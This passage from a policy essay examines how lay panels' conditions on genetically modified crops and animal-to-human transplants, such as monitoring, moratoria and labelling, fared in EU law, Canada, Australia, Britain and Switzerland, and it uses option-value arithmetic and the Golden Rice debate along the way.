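When the Danish panel met, the EU was revising its 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms. The panel supported the draft, which required both manufacturers and authorities to assess the risks before approval. The European Parliament and Council adopted the new version two years later as *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which is still in force with amendments.

A company that wants to sell a modified organism has to submit a monitoring plan with its application. The plan must aim to confirm that the assumptions in the environmental risk assessment were correct and to find harmful effects that the assessment did not anticipate. These aims correspond closely to uncertainty and ignorance, and the European Parliament and Council prescribed a different kind of observation for each. Where necessary, the company carries out case-specific monitoring, which looks for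 harms named in the assessment and lasts long enough to detect delayed ones. General surveillance looks for unanticipated effects.

Case-specific monitoring can have all five parts of a working scheme, but general surveillance cannot have a threshold, because nobody has named the harm in advance. It can do little more than collect reports of anything unusual from people such as farmers and vets and compare them with records of where the crop grew. It therefore depends on good site records, so the Danish panel's request for them may have been more useful than it looks.

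The written consent must state the monitoring requirements, including the duty to report to the European Commission and national authorities, according to a later Commission decision on EUR-Lex. It should also specify how long monitoring lasts and, where appropriate, any duties on sellers and users, according to EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation. The company must carry out the monitoring plan itself, which EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2002)359* (2002) describes as an obligation on the applicant to trace direct, indirect, delayed or unforeseen effects. The company doing the monitoring therefore has the most to lose from a bad result, although it has to report to public bodies. The Danish panel had accepted company checks only if they were open to outsiders and ran alongside well-funded public authorities.

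A crop can be stopped by a national ban or by the expiry of its consent. Under the 1990 directive, a member state could temporarily restrict or ban a modified organism on its territory if it had good reason to suspect a risk. The 2001 directive kept this power and also made consent temporary. Auken had complained in 1999 that lobbyists had misled the European Parliament about how long a consent should run before a review. The final directive limits a first consent to ten years, compared with the panel's seven.

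### Labelling in EU law, and the rules from 2028

Two EU regulations of 2003 set rules for labelling and tracing genetically modified food. Food made from a modified organism now needs a label even if no modified genes remain in it, so soya oil from modified beans carries one. Each business must tell the next in writing what it is passing on, and keep the record for five years. An ingredient needs no label if no more than 0.9 per cent of it is modified and the modified material is there by accident or was technically unavoidable. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed need no label either, which avoids the most burdensome part of the supply chain. The five-year rule suits recalls better than research, because the records may be gone if a harm takes ten years to appear.

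The rules did not end the dispute. According to Folketinget's *Fortsat strid om GMO-regler* (2006), a newsletter filed with the Danish parliament, Greenpeace and other critics said that the rules did not work as intended and that crops with worrying results in animal trials still reached the market. The expert panel that advises on EU approvals rejected the criticism.

In June 2026 the EU decided to exempt some plants from its existing rules. Since 2001, researchers have developed methods such as genome editing that change an organism's DNA at chosen locations (Council of the EU, 2026). The Norwegian panel had heard in 1996 that engineers inserted genes very imprecisely, so part of its reason for caution may not apply to these methods. The new regulation divides plants made with them into two categories, described in The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.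 NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding, and regulators will treat them as conventional plants after a check. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the existing rules, which require risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels.

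For NGT-1 plants, officials will look at the finished plant and disregard how the breeder made it. The Danish panel had wanted the process considered because it thought shoppers wanted to know about it. Seed bags will be labelled "NGT-1" and a public database will list the varieties, so farmers and organic growers can avoid them, but the final food will not need a label. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation also provides for monitoring of how patents and licences affect innovation, competitiveness and access to plant material, which addresses the panel's concern about monopolies. The European Commission states that the new rules apply from 17 July 2028 and that the existing ones cover all these plants until then.

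## When a conditional verdict is the right answer to ignorance

Panels have asked governments to wait, start small, watch for harm and keep their decisions reversible. All of these have drawbacks. A halt withholds a technology's benefits along with its harms, and monitoring can find a harm only after it has reached someone. Economists have a method for comparing such drawbacks, which shows fairly clearly when a conditional answer is better than a plain yes or no. It requires numbers that nobody has for a truly new technology, although some of its results hold for a wide range of numbers.

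### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studied the choice between developing a piece of wilderness and preserving it. Nobody can restore a wilderness after developing it, but people may learn later what it was worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a simplified example, in which the owner of a forest can clear it for farming today, or keep it for one period and then decide. The owner does not yet know whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in all if it does and 60 if it does not. Clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way.

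An owner who commits to keeping the forest for good gets 320 or 60, while one who waits gets 320 or 140, because the owner can still clear the forest after bad news. If good and bad news are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average and committing is worth 190. Waiting can also be better than clearing the forest at once, since an owner who has already cleared it cannot profit from good news.

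Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. (Environmental economists call this "quasi-option value" because they use "option value" for something else.) Option value exists only if people can learn something during the delay that might change the decision. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it could not get back, but the planet keeps warming.

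Few researchers have measured option value in environmental decisions, and the OECD chapter reports mixed results. In Costa Rica, option value justified protecting more forest, but it mattered much less than counting the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In Iowa, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay for a cleaner lake, now or after a year of learning more. Losing the chance to learn reduced what people would pay by an amount equal to more than 75 per cent of the average payment.

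### The four answers with numbers attached

The same reasoning applies to the four answers a panel can give. Suppose a technology has a 0.8 chance of being good and a 0.2 chance of being bad. A good one brings 100 units of benefit, or 90 if the country delays it. A bad one does 500 units of harm, or 50 if regulators catch the harm and withdraw it. Research during a moratorium has a 0.5 chance of exposing a bad technology, and monitoring after approval has a chance *d* of detecting the harm.

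| Answer | If the technology is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | −500 | −20 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not yet | 90 | 0 if research exposes it, otherwise −500 | 22 |
| Yes, with monitoring | 100 | −50 if monitoring catches it, otherwise −500 | −20 + 90*d* |

The average is the sum of each result multiplied by its probability. With a plain yes, the country gains 0.8 × 100 = 80 and loses 0.2 × 500 = 100, so it loses 20 on average even though the technology is probably good. With waiting, a good technology brings 0.8 × 90 = 72. Research misses half of the bad ones, which leaves a 0.1 chance of losing 500, or 50 on average, so the country gains 72 − 50 = 22 on average.

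Monitoring that catches nothing gives −20, the same as a plain yes. Monitoring beats a ban once *d* passes about 0.22 and beats waiting once *d* passes about 0.47. In the previous section's example of a slow illness, regulators had a one-in-three chance of seeing any case by the seventh year, which would give 10, better than a ban but worse than waiting. A panel that demands monitoring without asking how likely it is to catch anything may have given something close to a plain yes.

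The figure of 50 matters as much as *d*, because it rests on the assumption that withdrawal prevents most of the damage. If a bad technology still does 400 of damage after regulators have withdrawn it, then monitoring that detects every harm gives an average of 0, no better than a ban. A pig virus that had begun to spread between people might be such a case.

If research during the halt can reveal nothing, the country faces the same odds as before with a less valuable technology, and approving it then gives −28. Waiting beats a ban only if research exposes more than 28 per cent of bad technologies. So it matters a great deal whether scientists can learn the answer without releasing the technology.

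Many panels wanted both a delay and monitoring, which is a good combination here. If regulators wait, approve any technology that research has not shown to be harmful, and then monitor it, the average is 22 + 45*d*. This beats waiting alone if monitoring catches anything, and beats monitoring alone unless *d* is above about 0.93. But this calculation assumes that monitoring is free, and that it catches harms that research missed as easily as any others. The second assumption is doubtful, because those harms are probably slow or subtle.

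### The Collingridge dilemma

The example treats the chance of catching a harm and the cost of withdrawal as fixed, but in practice both tend to rise with time. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) centres on this dilemma. According to van de Poel's restatement in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), people can still shape a technology in its early phases but are uncertain about its social effects. Later they may know the effects, but by then the technology is often so entrenched that the bad ones are hard to overcome.

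Suppose an early review would catch a fifth of bad technologies, with a loss of 50 for each one withdrawn. The average outcome would be −2. If a late review would catch four-fifths, but only after each bad technology had done 400 in damage, the average would be −4. A country that had to rely on only one of these reviews would do slightly better with a ban.

Staged introduction can avoid this problem by keeping use small until the late review. If that review still catches four-fifths of bad technologies, withdrawing one still means a loss of 50, and slower growth reduces the value of a good technology to 90, the average is 44, twice the average from waiting. The four-fifths rate is the weakest assumption, because a small group of users will seldom reveal a rare harm.

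Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction, so that designers can avoid bad effects before a technology reaches anyone. Van de Poel thinks prediction is worthwhile but limited, since surprises will still happen. He adds that it can draw attention to lurid and unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who devised that scenario, later wrote that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

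Van de Poel favours introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using what people learn to improve it. He takes this approach from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed by limited experiments, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought planners know too little to do better than proceed by small steps and trial and error.

### Where the numbers run out

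Nobody who judges a new technology knows that its chance of being bad is 0.2. In the example, approving the technology outright is better than rejecting it outright if that chance is below one in six, and worse if it is higher. No witness could honestly tell a panel whether a new technology's chance of being bad is above or below one in six.

The case for waiting depends much less on this figure. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than either a plain yes or a plain no whenever the chance that the technology is bad is between about 4 and 26 per cent. A panel can therefore be badly wrong about the odds and still choose well, which is probably the best argument for conditional answers under uncertainty.

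Ignorance is harder to deal with. The 500 stands for a harm that somebody has thought of and estimated. If nobody has imagined a harm, nobody can estimate its size or *d*, or design research to expose it. Van de Poel does not require a technology's benefits to outweigh its risks, because that comparison needs fairly accurate knowledge of both. He asks only that people can reasonably expect some social benefit.

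The example also leaves out who gains and who loses. A country could gain 22 on average while one village bore all the losses. The example also treats the technology as good or bad from the start, but a condition can lead developers to build a safer version, as the rejection of antibiotic-resistance markers was meant to do.

Even without numbers, a panel can ask whether research could find a harm before release, whether a harm would show early, and whether withdrawal would undo it. If its witnesses have good grounds for answering no to all three, neither a moratorium nor monitoring will help much, and the panel has little choice but to approve or reject the technology outright.

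### Lay conditions beside van de Poel's list

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it, and he regards its introduction as an experiment on society. He therefore started from the rules for experiments on people in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American regulations known as the Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. He then rewrote the rules for technologies as sixteen conditions. The table groups these conditions and sets beside each group the closest demand from the panels in the earlier sections.

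| Van de Poel's conditions | Closest demand from a lay panel |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable means of learning first | Canadian panellists wanted longer animal experiments before any patient received an organ |
| Monitor, and be able and willing to change or stop | The Danish panel wanted field records and a licence of at most seven years |
| Contain risks and scale up deliberately | The French waste panel wanted full-scale tests first |
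| Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | The British waste panel wanted to leave options open |
| Do not undermine resilience, the ability to cope with surprises | The Danish panel wanted gene and seed banks |
| Expect social benefits | The Norwegian panel saw no need for modified food |
| Make clear who is responsible for what | Some Canadian panellists wanted an accountability structure |
| Inform people, and let them influence the experiment and withdraw from it | The Danish panel wanted labels that gave shoppers a real choice |
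| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Canadian panellists wanted legislation before any transplants |
| Share hazards and benefits fairly, and protect vulnerable people | The British embryo-editing jury wanted access through public health services |
| Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | The Danish panel wanted producers to pay into a compensation fund |

The close match matters because van de Poel started from medical codes while the panels started from their own questions. It is weaker evidence than it looks, since the table draws on six panels and several of them heard from specialists in law or ethics who would have known those codes. Still, the match makes it hard to dismiss the panels' demands as the reactions of people who had not understood the subject.

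Labels let each shopper decide whether to consent, as a patient does before an operation. Van de Poel rejects individual consent as a general rule for technology, because it would let any affected person veto a technology however much it benefited everyone else, and because the information people would need may not exist. He replaces it with collective approval, and adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a few people. Collective approval fits the panels' subjects fairly well, because people who live beside a waste store can't refuse it individually.

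The Danish panel was stricter than van de Poel about who does the monitoring, because his list asks only for a clear division of responsibilities. Like the panel, he names no result that would end the experiment. He did not intend the list as a checklist, and he allows strong moral reasons to override any item on it. This flexibility suits a public debate better than a licence, because a company needs to know which failure would end its approval. Others have since used the framework in particular cases. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, for example, applies it to AI at work.

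### The objection that precaution blocks every course

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that a strong precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance. Banning a technology may also cause serious harm, for example to patients it would have cured, so the principle forbids the ban too. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people who apply it notice some dangers and overlook others.

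The philosopher Henk van den Belt reached a similar conclusion by criticizing Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to worship God. His reply, quoted in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), is that a jealous Odin might exist instead, in which case worshipping God would carry an infinite penalty. Since nobody can rule Odin out completely, the same argument also makes it rational not to worship God. A precautionary rule that lets any conceivable catastrophe settle the matter has the same fault, because people can conceive of a catastrophe resulting from either choice.

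This is a strong objection to rejecting a technology solely because of what might happen, but it is weaker against most lay verdicts. The Norwegian panel, for instance, also weighed how little its country would lose by waiting. The worked example also compares losses on both sides, and waiting does better than a ban partly because a ban gives up a technology that is probably good.

But Sunstein's point about overlooked dangers applies to panels. They mostly asked witnesses about the risks of the technology and seldom about the harms of going without it. The Canadian forums were a partial exception, since a transplant recipient testified at most of them. Panels also hear little from people in other countries. A panel in a district where children were going blind from a vitamin deficiency could not have given the Norwegian reason for waiting.

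### What delay may have cost in India

Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how much the rice would help, Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years by not introducing it between 2002 and 2012. This measure counts years of illness as well as early death.

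They then used option value to work out what could justify the delay. In their model, the Indian government fears that the rice would bring some further irreversible cost, and expects to learn in about ten years whether it would, with even odds either way. Introducing the rice at once is worth 2.76 billion dollars minus the feared cost. Waiting is worth 1.07 billion, because the rice then has only an even chance of being introduced and its benefits come later. So waiting is better only if the feared cost exceeds about 1.7 billion dollars, or 199 million a year over a decade.

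The model favors waiting in one respect, because it deducts the whole feared cost from immediate introduction even though that cost has only an even chance of being real. Deducting half of it would double the threshold to about 3.4 billion dollars. The calculation shows how large the feared cost had to be for waiting to be the better choice, but not whether the fear was justified.

The starting date is the weakest part. PhilRice (2014), the Philippine government's rice institute, reported that trial Golden Rice plants had reached the target level of beta-carotene but yielded less on average than the local varieties farmers already preferred. It expected a delay while researchers worked on other versions. Glenn Stone of Washington University in St. Louis wrote in WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* (2015) that after more than 14 years of breeding, the best varieties still yielded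 less than otherwise identical rice. Stone and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher at the University of Sussex, later called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve one insertion of the genes at a time, which makes it very expensive to try many insertions side by side, so breeders had to cross a single version into local varieties. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the figure of 1.4 million comes from comparing what happened with a hypothetical history in which breeders tried more versions and one of them yielded well.

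Critics also objected that people can get vitamin A in other ways. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that affordable alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, but replied that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa even though alternatives have existed for years. Even if technical problems explain most of the decade, each further year of delay would have meant many lost life years if the rice was ready and children ate it. Earlier studies for India estimated the benefit at about 204,000 life years annually. The 1.4 million is best read as an estimate of what is at stake in such a delay, not as a count of people the opponents harmed.

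Wesseler does not oppose waiting in general. According to the OECD chapter, he suggested in 2000 that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value. At the time, Europeans were deciding whether to replace crops that already fed them well.

### A halt that asks for proof

In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit, citing "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties", and barred commercial growing until the government agencies submitted proof of safety and compliance with the law (TRT World, *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*). The rice's developers pointed out that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat. Those judgements did not settle how the crop would affect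 Philippine farmland, so the court was not simply ignoring the evidence.

The exit condition is flawed because, like some of the Canadian demands, it requires proof that nobody can give, so waiting has little option value. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the rulings. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), citing a US government document, reported that the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

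Opponents made a more workable objection to a different rice, enriched with iron and zinc, which the Philippines has since approved. In June 2026, MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, called for the government to suspend it, partly because the country's monitoring was inadequate, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. The government could meet that objection by improving its monitoring and showing that it had done so.

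### The cost of acting too late

Defenders of precaution respond to estimates like the Indian one by questioning whether anyone can know the benefits and risks in advance. In *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Andy Stirling, Erik Millstone and Dominic Glover, who also criticised the claims for Golden Rice, argued that critics of costly overregulation assume reliable and complete knowledge of both. They thought regulators could learn about each product only by testing it. They also said precaution need not block innovation, since rules can direct it towards safer and more useful products.

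Stirling and his colleagues' main example is BSE, whose human form had killed 177 people in Britain by June 2014. They write that adequate early measures would have cost about £20 million, and that failing to take them eventually cost the government more than £20 billion. If Britain had spent the £20 million, nobody would have seen evidence that the money was well spent. Successful precautions therefore tend to look like waste, which biases any comparison that relies on recorded losses.

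Both examples were picked because they turned out badly, so neither shows how often caution is worthwhile. They do show how much the right verdict depends on what people give up by being cautious. Spending £20 million to avoid a £20 billion loss makes sense if the chance of the loss is above one in 1,000, and few people in 1990 could have ruled that out. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, delaying Golden Rice makes sense only if the feared cost is at least 61 per cent of the rice's total benefits. A panel that cannot estimate the odds can still find out which case its technology resembles by asking who goes without while the country waits, and what they lose.

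## What happened to the conditions afterwards

The worked example in the previous section depends on scientists doing research during a halt and regulators acting on what monitoring finds. Other people decide whether to do these things after the panel has finished. Animal-to-human transplants are the best case to follow, because Canadian panellists judged them in 2001 and surgeons have since put pig organs into patients.

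### Canada after 2001

The Canadian Public Health Association sent its report to the health minister in January 2002. Just over half of the panellists had opposed going ahead with xenotransplantation at that time, and the association's advisory group told the minister to wait. Health Canada set up a working group and ordered papers on the infection risk, the law, other countries' policies and the options for regulation. Health Canada would then make "a policy decision" about trials, according to the Government of Canada's *Revised Fact Sheet on Xenotransplantation*. That promise was still on the government's website in 2021, although the text seems to date from about 2002.

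Cheng (2015), in *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, compared Canadian and Australian policy and found that Canada still had no official policy. Health Canada had revised its technical standards, but slowly, and some scholars read the delay as a "de facto moratorium". Because nobody had announced a halt, it had no clear end. Researchers also disagreed about what Canada's policy was. Cheng lists Canada among the countries that permit trials, while a European comparison that includes Hansson and Lundin's *Nordic countries* (2010) classes it as restrictive.

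It is hard to tell whether the forums kept animal organs out of Canadian patients, because two rules would have restricted animal transplants even if the forums had never met. Health Canada had told hospitals in March 1999, two years before the forums, that they could do such transplants only within an authorised trial. By March 2002 nobody had applied to run one, according to a government statement on openparliament.ca. Health Canada had also excluded animal transplants from its Special Access Program, which lets doctors obtain unapproved treatments for individual patients. That exclusion mattered because American patients later received pig organs through a similar programme before any formal trial began.

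The halt also had no force outside Canada. Cheng reports that a doctor in Mexico City treated at least 22 children and teenagers, including two Canadians, with pig cells for diabetes from 2001. Scientists elsewhere criticised the work, and Mexican authorities eventually ended it. In 2004 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, urged countries to allow animal transplants only under effective national control and surveillance.

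Officials thought the consultation had changed how they worked. Jones and Einsiedel (2011), in *Institutional policy learning and public consultation*, interviewed people who had taken part in the early policy discussions and the consultation, who described a broader shift towards openness and linked it specifically to this exercise. Cheng adds that Health Canada later built its own staff expertise in public engagement. This fits the advisory group's last recommendation, that the government consider citizen forums for other complex questions.

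The interviews should be read with some caution, because Einsiedel had been a member of the advisory group and the officials were judging their own institution. Even if the ministry did become more open, that is a different result from the one most panellists had discussed, which was whether and when a trial could start.

### Australia's five years

Australia's halt came from a national inquiry, not a lay panel. In March 2000 newspapers reported that a Sydney hospital's ethics committee had approved a small trial of pig cells in people with diabetes. Virologists objected, and by August the trial was on hold. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which funds medical research and issues ethical guidance, set up a working party that held public consultations, open to anyone, in 2002 and 2004. The second drew 377 people to meetings and 343 written submissions.

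According to Cheng, the working party asked how Australia should proceed, whereas the Canadians could also discuss whether to proceed at all. Even so, the Australian consultation seems to have affected the outcome. The working party at first opposed a moratorium on all such trials, but its final report recommended no trials of whole animal organs for at least five years, partly because of public concern about animal welfare. It recommended an "extremely cautious" go-ahead for trials of animal cells. The council halted both kinds of trial.

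Unlike the Canadian halt, this one had a set length, a review date, an expert panel that the council told to follow the science and report back, and hospital ethics committees to enforce it, although no law was involved. Krelle (2004), in *NHMRC sets five-year moratorium on organ xenotransplantation*, quotes no statute but reports the chief executive's view that the council's guidelines were enough for the committees to forbid the research.

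In August 2008 the council held a workshop with experts from Australia, New Zealand, Europe and the United States, and in December 2009 it ended the moratorium on schedule. *Xenotransplantation ban lifted in Australia* (Dean, 2009) reports that the council now considered the risks "minimal and acceptable" if properly regulated. The council cited newer science on animal viruses and guidance from the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency.

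It is debatable how far new evidence had settled the original worry. Anthony d'Apice, a transplant researcher who welcomed the decision, said that the world had moved forward since 2004 by developing guidelines, "not by conducting clinical trials". The council's discussion paper argued that breeders could manage the risk by selecting and screening their herds. Cheng objects that the paper left out the main limit of screening, that tests can detect only known viruses. The paper's argument therefore gives no reason to worry less about unknown viruses than in 2004.

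The council attached two conditions to the new policy, listed in the Science Media Centre's *Animal to human transplants get the Aussie go-ahead*. Research could proceed once there was a robust system of oversight, including a surveillance strategy and a patient register, and once the council had issued guidance for researchers and ethics committees. Neither existed yet. The five-year halt had slowed this work, and the council's paper acknowledged that regulatory guidelines and secure housing for donor pigs had fallen behind. In 2016 *Ethical issues with xenotransplantation clinical trials* still described Australian guidance as limited, and the chapter meant to fill the gap was a draft. A moratorium does not produce the oversight needed when it ends unless someone is assigned to prepare it.

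### Pig organs in patients

American surgeons transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a patient in 2022, and American regulators approved the first formal trials of pig kidneys and livers in 2025, according to *Governance, regulation and public trust in xenotransplantation* (Fovargue, 2026). Surgeons in China have also transplanted pig livers and kidneys into patients. The first operation in an American kidney trial took place at NYU Langone Health and used a kidney from a pig with ten gene edits.

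HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) reports that by November 2026 United Therapeutics had begun a second kidney trial and won approval for a small heart trial, and that eGenesis planned to start a 33-patient kidney trial in January. The article describes Molly Falco, who had just become the first person known to have lived for a year with a pig kidney. The surgeons and regulators were working under American law, so they had no duty to meet the Canadian panellists' conditions. But the panellists' three main concerns (infection, alternatives and regulation) are reasonable criteria for judging the trials.

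The record on infection is mixed. The pig heart transplanted in 2022 carried a known pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, which spread to the patient. He died 60 days after the operation, and Denner (2025), in *Role of a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, in Xenotransplantation*, writes that the virus "likely contributed" to his death. Laboratory staff had tested the donor pig for the virus with a nasal swab. *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* describes this method as flawed, partly because the nasal infection typically appears in young animals. Doctors then gave the patient antiviral drugs that work well against human cytomegalovirus but not against the pig virus.

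The Canadian panellists had feared known pig viruses as well as unknown ones. The first serious infection came from a known virus that people could test for but missed. Better testing should prevent a repeat, and laboratory work before a first transplant can solve this kind of problem.

Whether such an infection would spread to other people matters more to the public, and so far there is no sign of it. Jhelum, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Porcine Cytomegalovirus/Porcine Roseolovirus, Previously Transmitted During Xenotransplantation, Does Not Infect Human 293T*, note that the virus is very common in pigs, including those sent to slaughter, yet doctors have reported no infections in people outside transplants. It also did not infect the human cell line they tested.

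Later patients have had better results. Mint's *Pig kidney keeps 66-year-old man off dialysis for 9 months* reports that Tim Andrews lived for 271 days with a kidney from a pig with 69 gene edits, some of them meant to reduce the risk from viruses, and that his doctors detected no pig viruses or other pig pathogens. A 1999 study looked for the retroviruses that pigs carry in their own DNA in 160 people who had been exposed to living pig tissue, and found no infection. By the rule in the section on monitoring, finding no cases among 160 people is still compatible with a true rate of 2 per cent. Most of the 160 also had only brief contact, because doctors had passed their blood through pig tissue outside the body, whereas a transplanted kidney stays in place for months or years.

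The trials include lifelong monitoring, which the Canadian panellists had rated highly. United Therapeutics says it will follow the participants in its second kidney trial for the rest of their lives. However, the company combines the usual three phases of a drug trial into one and measures the main results at 24 weeks. Andrews's kidney, a different product, developed blood vessel damage only after about six months and then failed. His transplant would probably have counted as a success in a trial with the same cut-off.

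Many of the panellists had wanted Canada to try recruiting more human donors first, and their concern about alternatives remains unresolved. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and surgeons did fewer than 26,000 kidney transplants last year, according to HealthDay. Adam Negri, a bioethicist at the University of Western Ontario, told The New York Times that recruiting more donors, living or dead, would probably be far cheaper and reach more people. Companies have addressed the concern for individual patients but not for health policy. The second United Therapeutics trial takes people who cannot have a human kidney, or who are more likely to die or go without one than to receive one within five years.

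The United States has come closest to meeting the concern about regulation, since regulators review each trial and the companies raise their pigs in pathogen-free buildings. But companies are already preparing to sell organs commercially. Texas Public Radio's *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* (2026) reports that United Therapeutics opened its third such building, in Houston, in October 2026 to be ready for commercial production, although regulators have not yet approved any of its organs. The company's surgeon in charge reasonably argued that approval would help few patients without enough organs. However, the company will already have spent the money when regulators decide, which can make a staged introduction hard to stop.

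### The crops in Britain and Switzerland

The two British juries that wanted commercial growing to stay on hold reported in September 2003. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government opposed growing the modified beet and oilseed rape, which had harmed farmland wildlife in the field trials, but agreed in principle to the modified maize, which had not. Farmers would have to manage the maize as the researchers had, and Bayer CropScience would need to provide new evidence when its European licence ran out in 2006. The company withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions would make it uneconomic.

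The government decided on each crop according to its trial results, so this halt ended on the basis of evidence. The juries' influence is less clear. The government had planned the trials before the juries met. It then ended them, although the jurors wanted them to continue for the long term, and it did not take genetically modified food off the shelves as they had asked. Food labelling was extended, but through EU regulations already agreed in 2003. Britain's conditional approval had the effect of a refusal, because a company can withdraw rather than accept the conditions. If the crop was worth growing only without supervision, that is not a fault in the conditions.

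In a national vote in November 2005, about 56 per cent of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, which still allowed research and imports. The government paid for a national research programme on the benefits and risks, and in 2010 Parliament extended the ban by three years, partly to wait for the programme's results. In 2012 the researchers reported that they had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification as such, and that the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. Parliament extended the ban again that December and has done so several times since, most recently until the end of 2030.

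The second finding, that there was little need, explains better than political habit why the ban stayed after the research came in. The Norwegian panel had given the same reason in 1996. Swiss politicians have also had to consider the new question of how to regulate plants made by genome editing. Both are reasons for a long-term policy, and further safety research would not remove them. Parliament has mostly stopped waiting for an answer, although a law that expires every few years suggests that one is on its way.

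Panels on genetically modified food have had no more encouraging results elsewhere. Dryzek and colleagues ask why governments sponsor such panels when they can expect more cautious advice than they want. They add that the panels can hardly make policy more legitimate if their advice has little effect on it.

### Whether halts end on evidence

Two other halts in transplant medicine, neither requested by a lay panel, had clear ways to end. In the late 1990s the American regulator, the FDA, suspended animal-transplant trials after laboratory work showed that pig retroviruses could infect human cells. In 2007 a diabetes charity, JDRF, halted the use of an enzyme in transplants of human insulin-producing cells because the enzyme was made using material from cow brains, which carried a remote risk of the human form of BSE. The table lists both alongside the halts described above, using Cheng's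 account for the transplants.

| Halt | Who could enforce it | What would end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trials of animal transplants, late 1990s | The FDA | New consent forms, and screening of animals and patients | Researchers could resume after five months |
| Canadian advice on animal transplants, 2001 | Health Canada, under its existing rules | Progress on "critical issues", with no test | No announced decision |
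| Australian trials of animal transplants, 2004 | Hospital ethics committees | A review after five years | The council ended it on time |
| Suspect enzyme in human cell transplants, 2007 | JDRF and the transplant programmes | A safe enzyme and regulators' approval | The Australian programme lost "many months" |
| Growing modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | The federal government | An end date | Parliament kept renewing it |

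Ending each of the two shortest halts required something that particular people could produce. These were also easier cases. The FDA was waiting only for safeguards in case pig viruses infected patients, not for evidence of whether they would, and transplant programmes could buy a different enzyme. A lay panel that wants to know whether a technology is acceptable at all cannot set such a simple test.

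An end date required someone to make a public decision and give reasons, though it did not produce evidence. Australians could therefore criticise the council's reasons in 2009, whereas Canadians had no comparable decision to criticise.

### Where conditions get lost

Some conditions are lost in the reporting. The clearest example involving a lay panel is the British food regulator's 2003 press release, which led with a jury's approval of the sale of genetically modified food and played down its unanimous concern about growing the crops. In 2009 the Australian council said that animal-to-human transplants could proceed once its two conditions were in place, and news items announced a "go-ahead". The Science Media Centre's text did list the conditions, and d'Apice warned in it that trials would not start at once. The company that hoped to run a trial still said that it would apply "quite quickly".

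A condition can also be left with no one responsible for meeting it. The Canadian advisory group asked for alternatives to be explored further and for strict legislation, but did not name who should do either or by when. In 1997, after two expert reports, Britain set up an authority to review every proposed trial of animal transplants. When companies moved their research elsewhere, the government closed the authority and left the matter to local ethics committees. Lang and Griessler (2013), in *Decision-making on Complex and Sensitive Issues*, link the closure to the decline of the research. Closing the authority was an understandable saving, but the research has since revived.

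The panels' most common failure, and the one they could most easily avoid, is not saying what would end the wait. The Canadian report is the clearest example, since it gives no test for when its "critical issues" have been resolved. Without such a test, someone who wants to run a trial has no target to meet, and a panellist who wanted to wait has no grounds to object when the wait ends.

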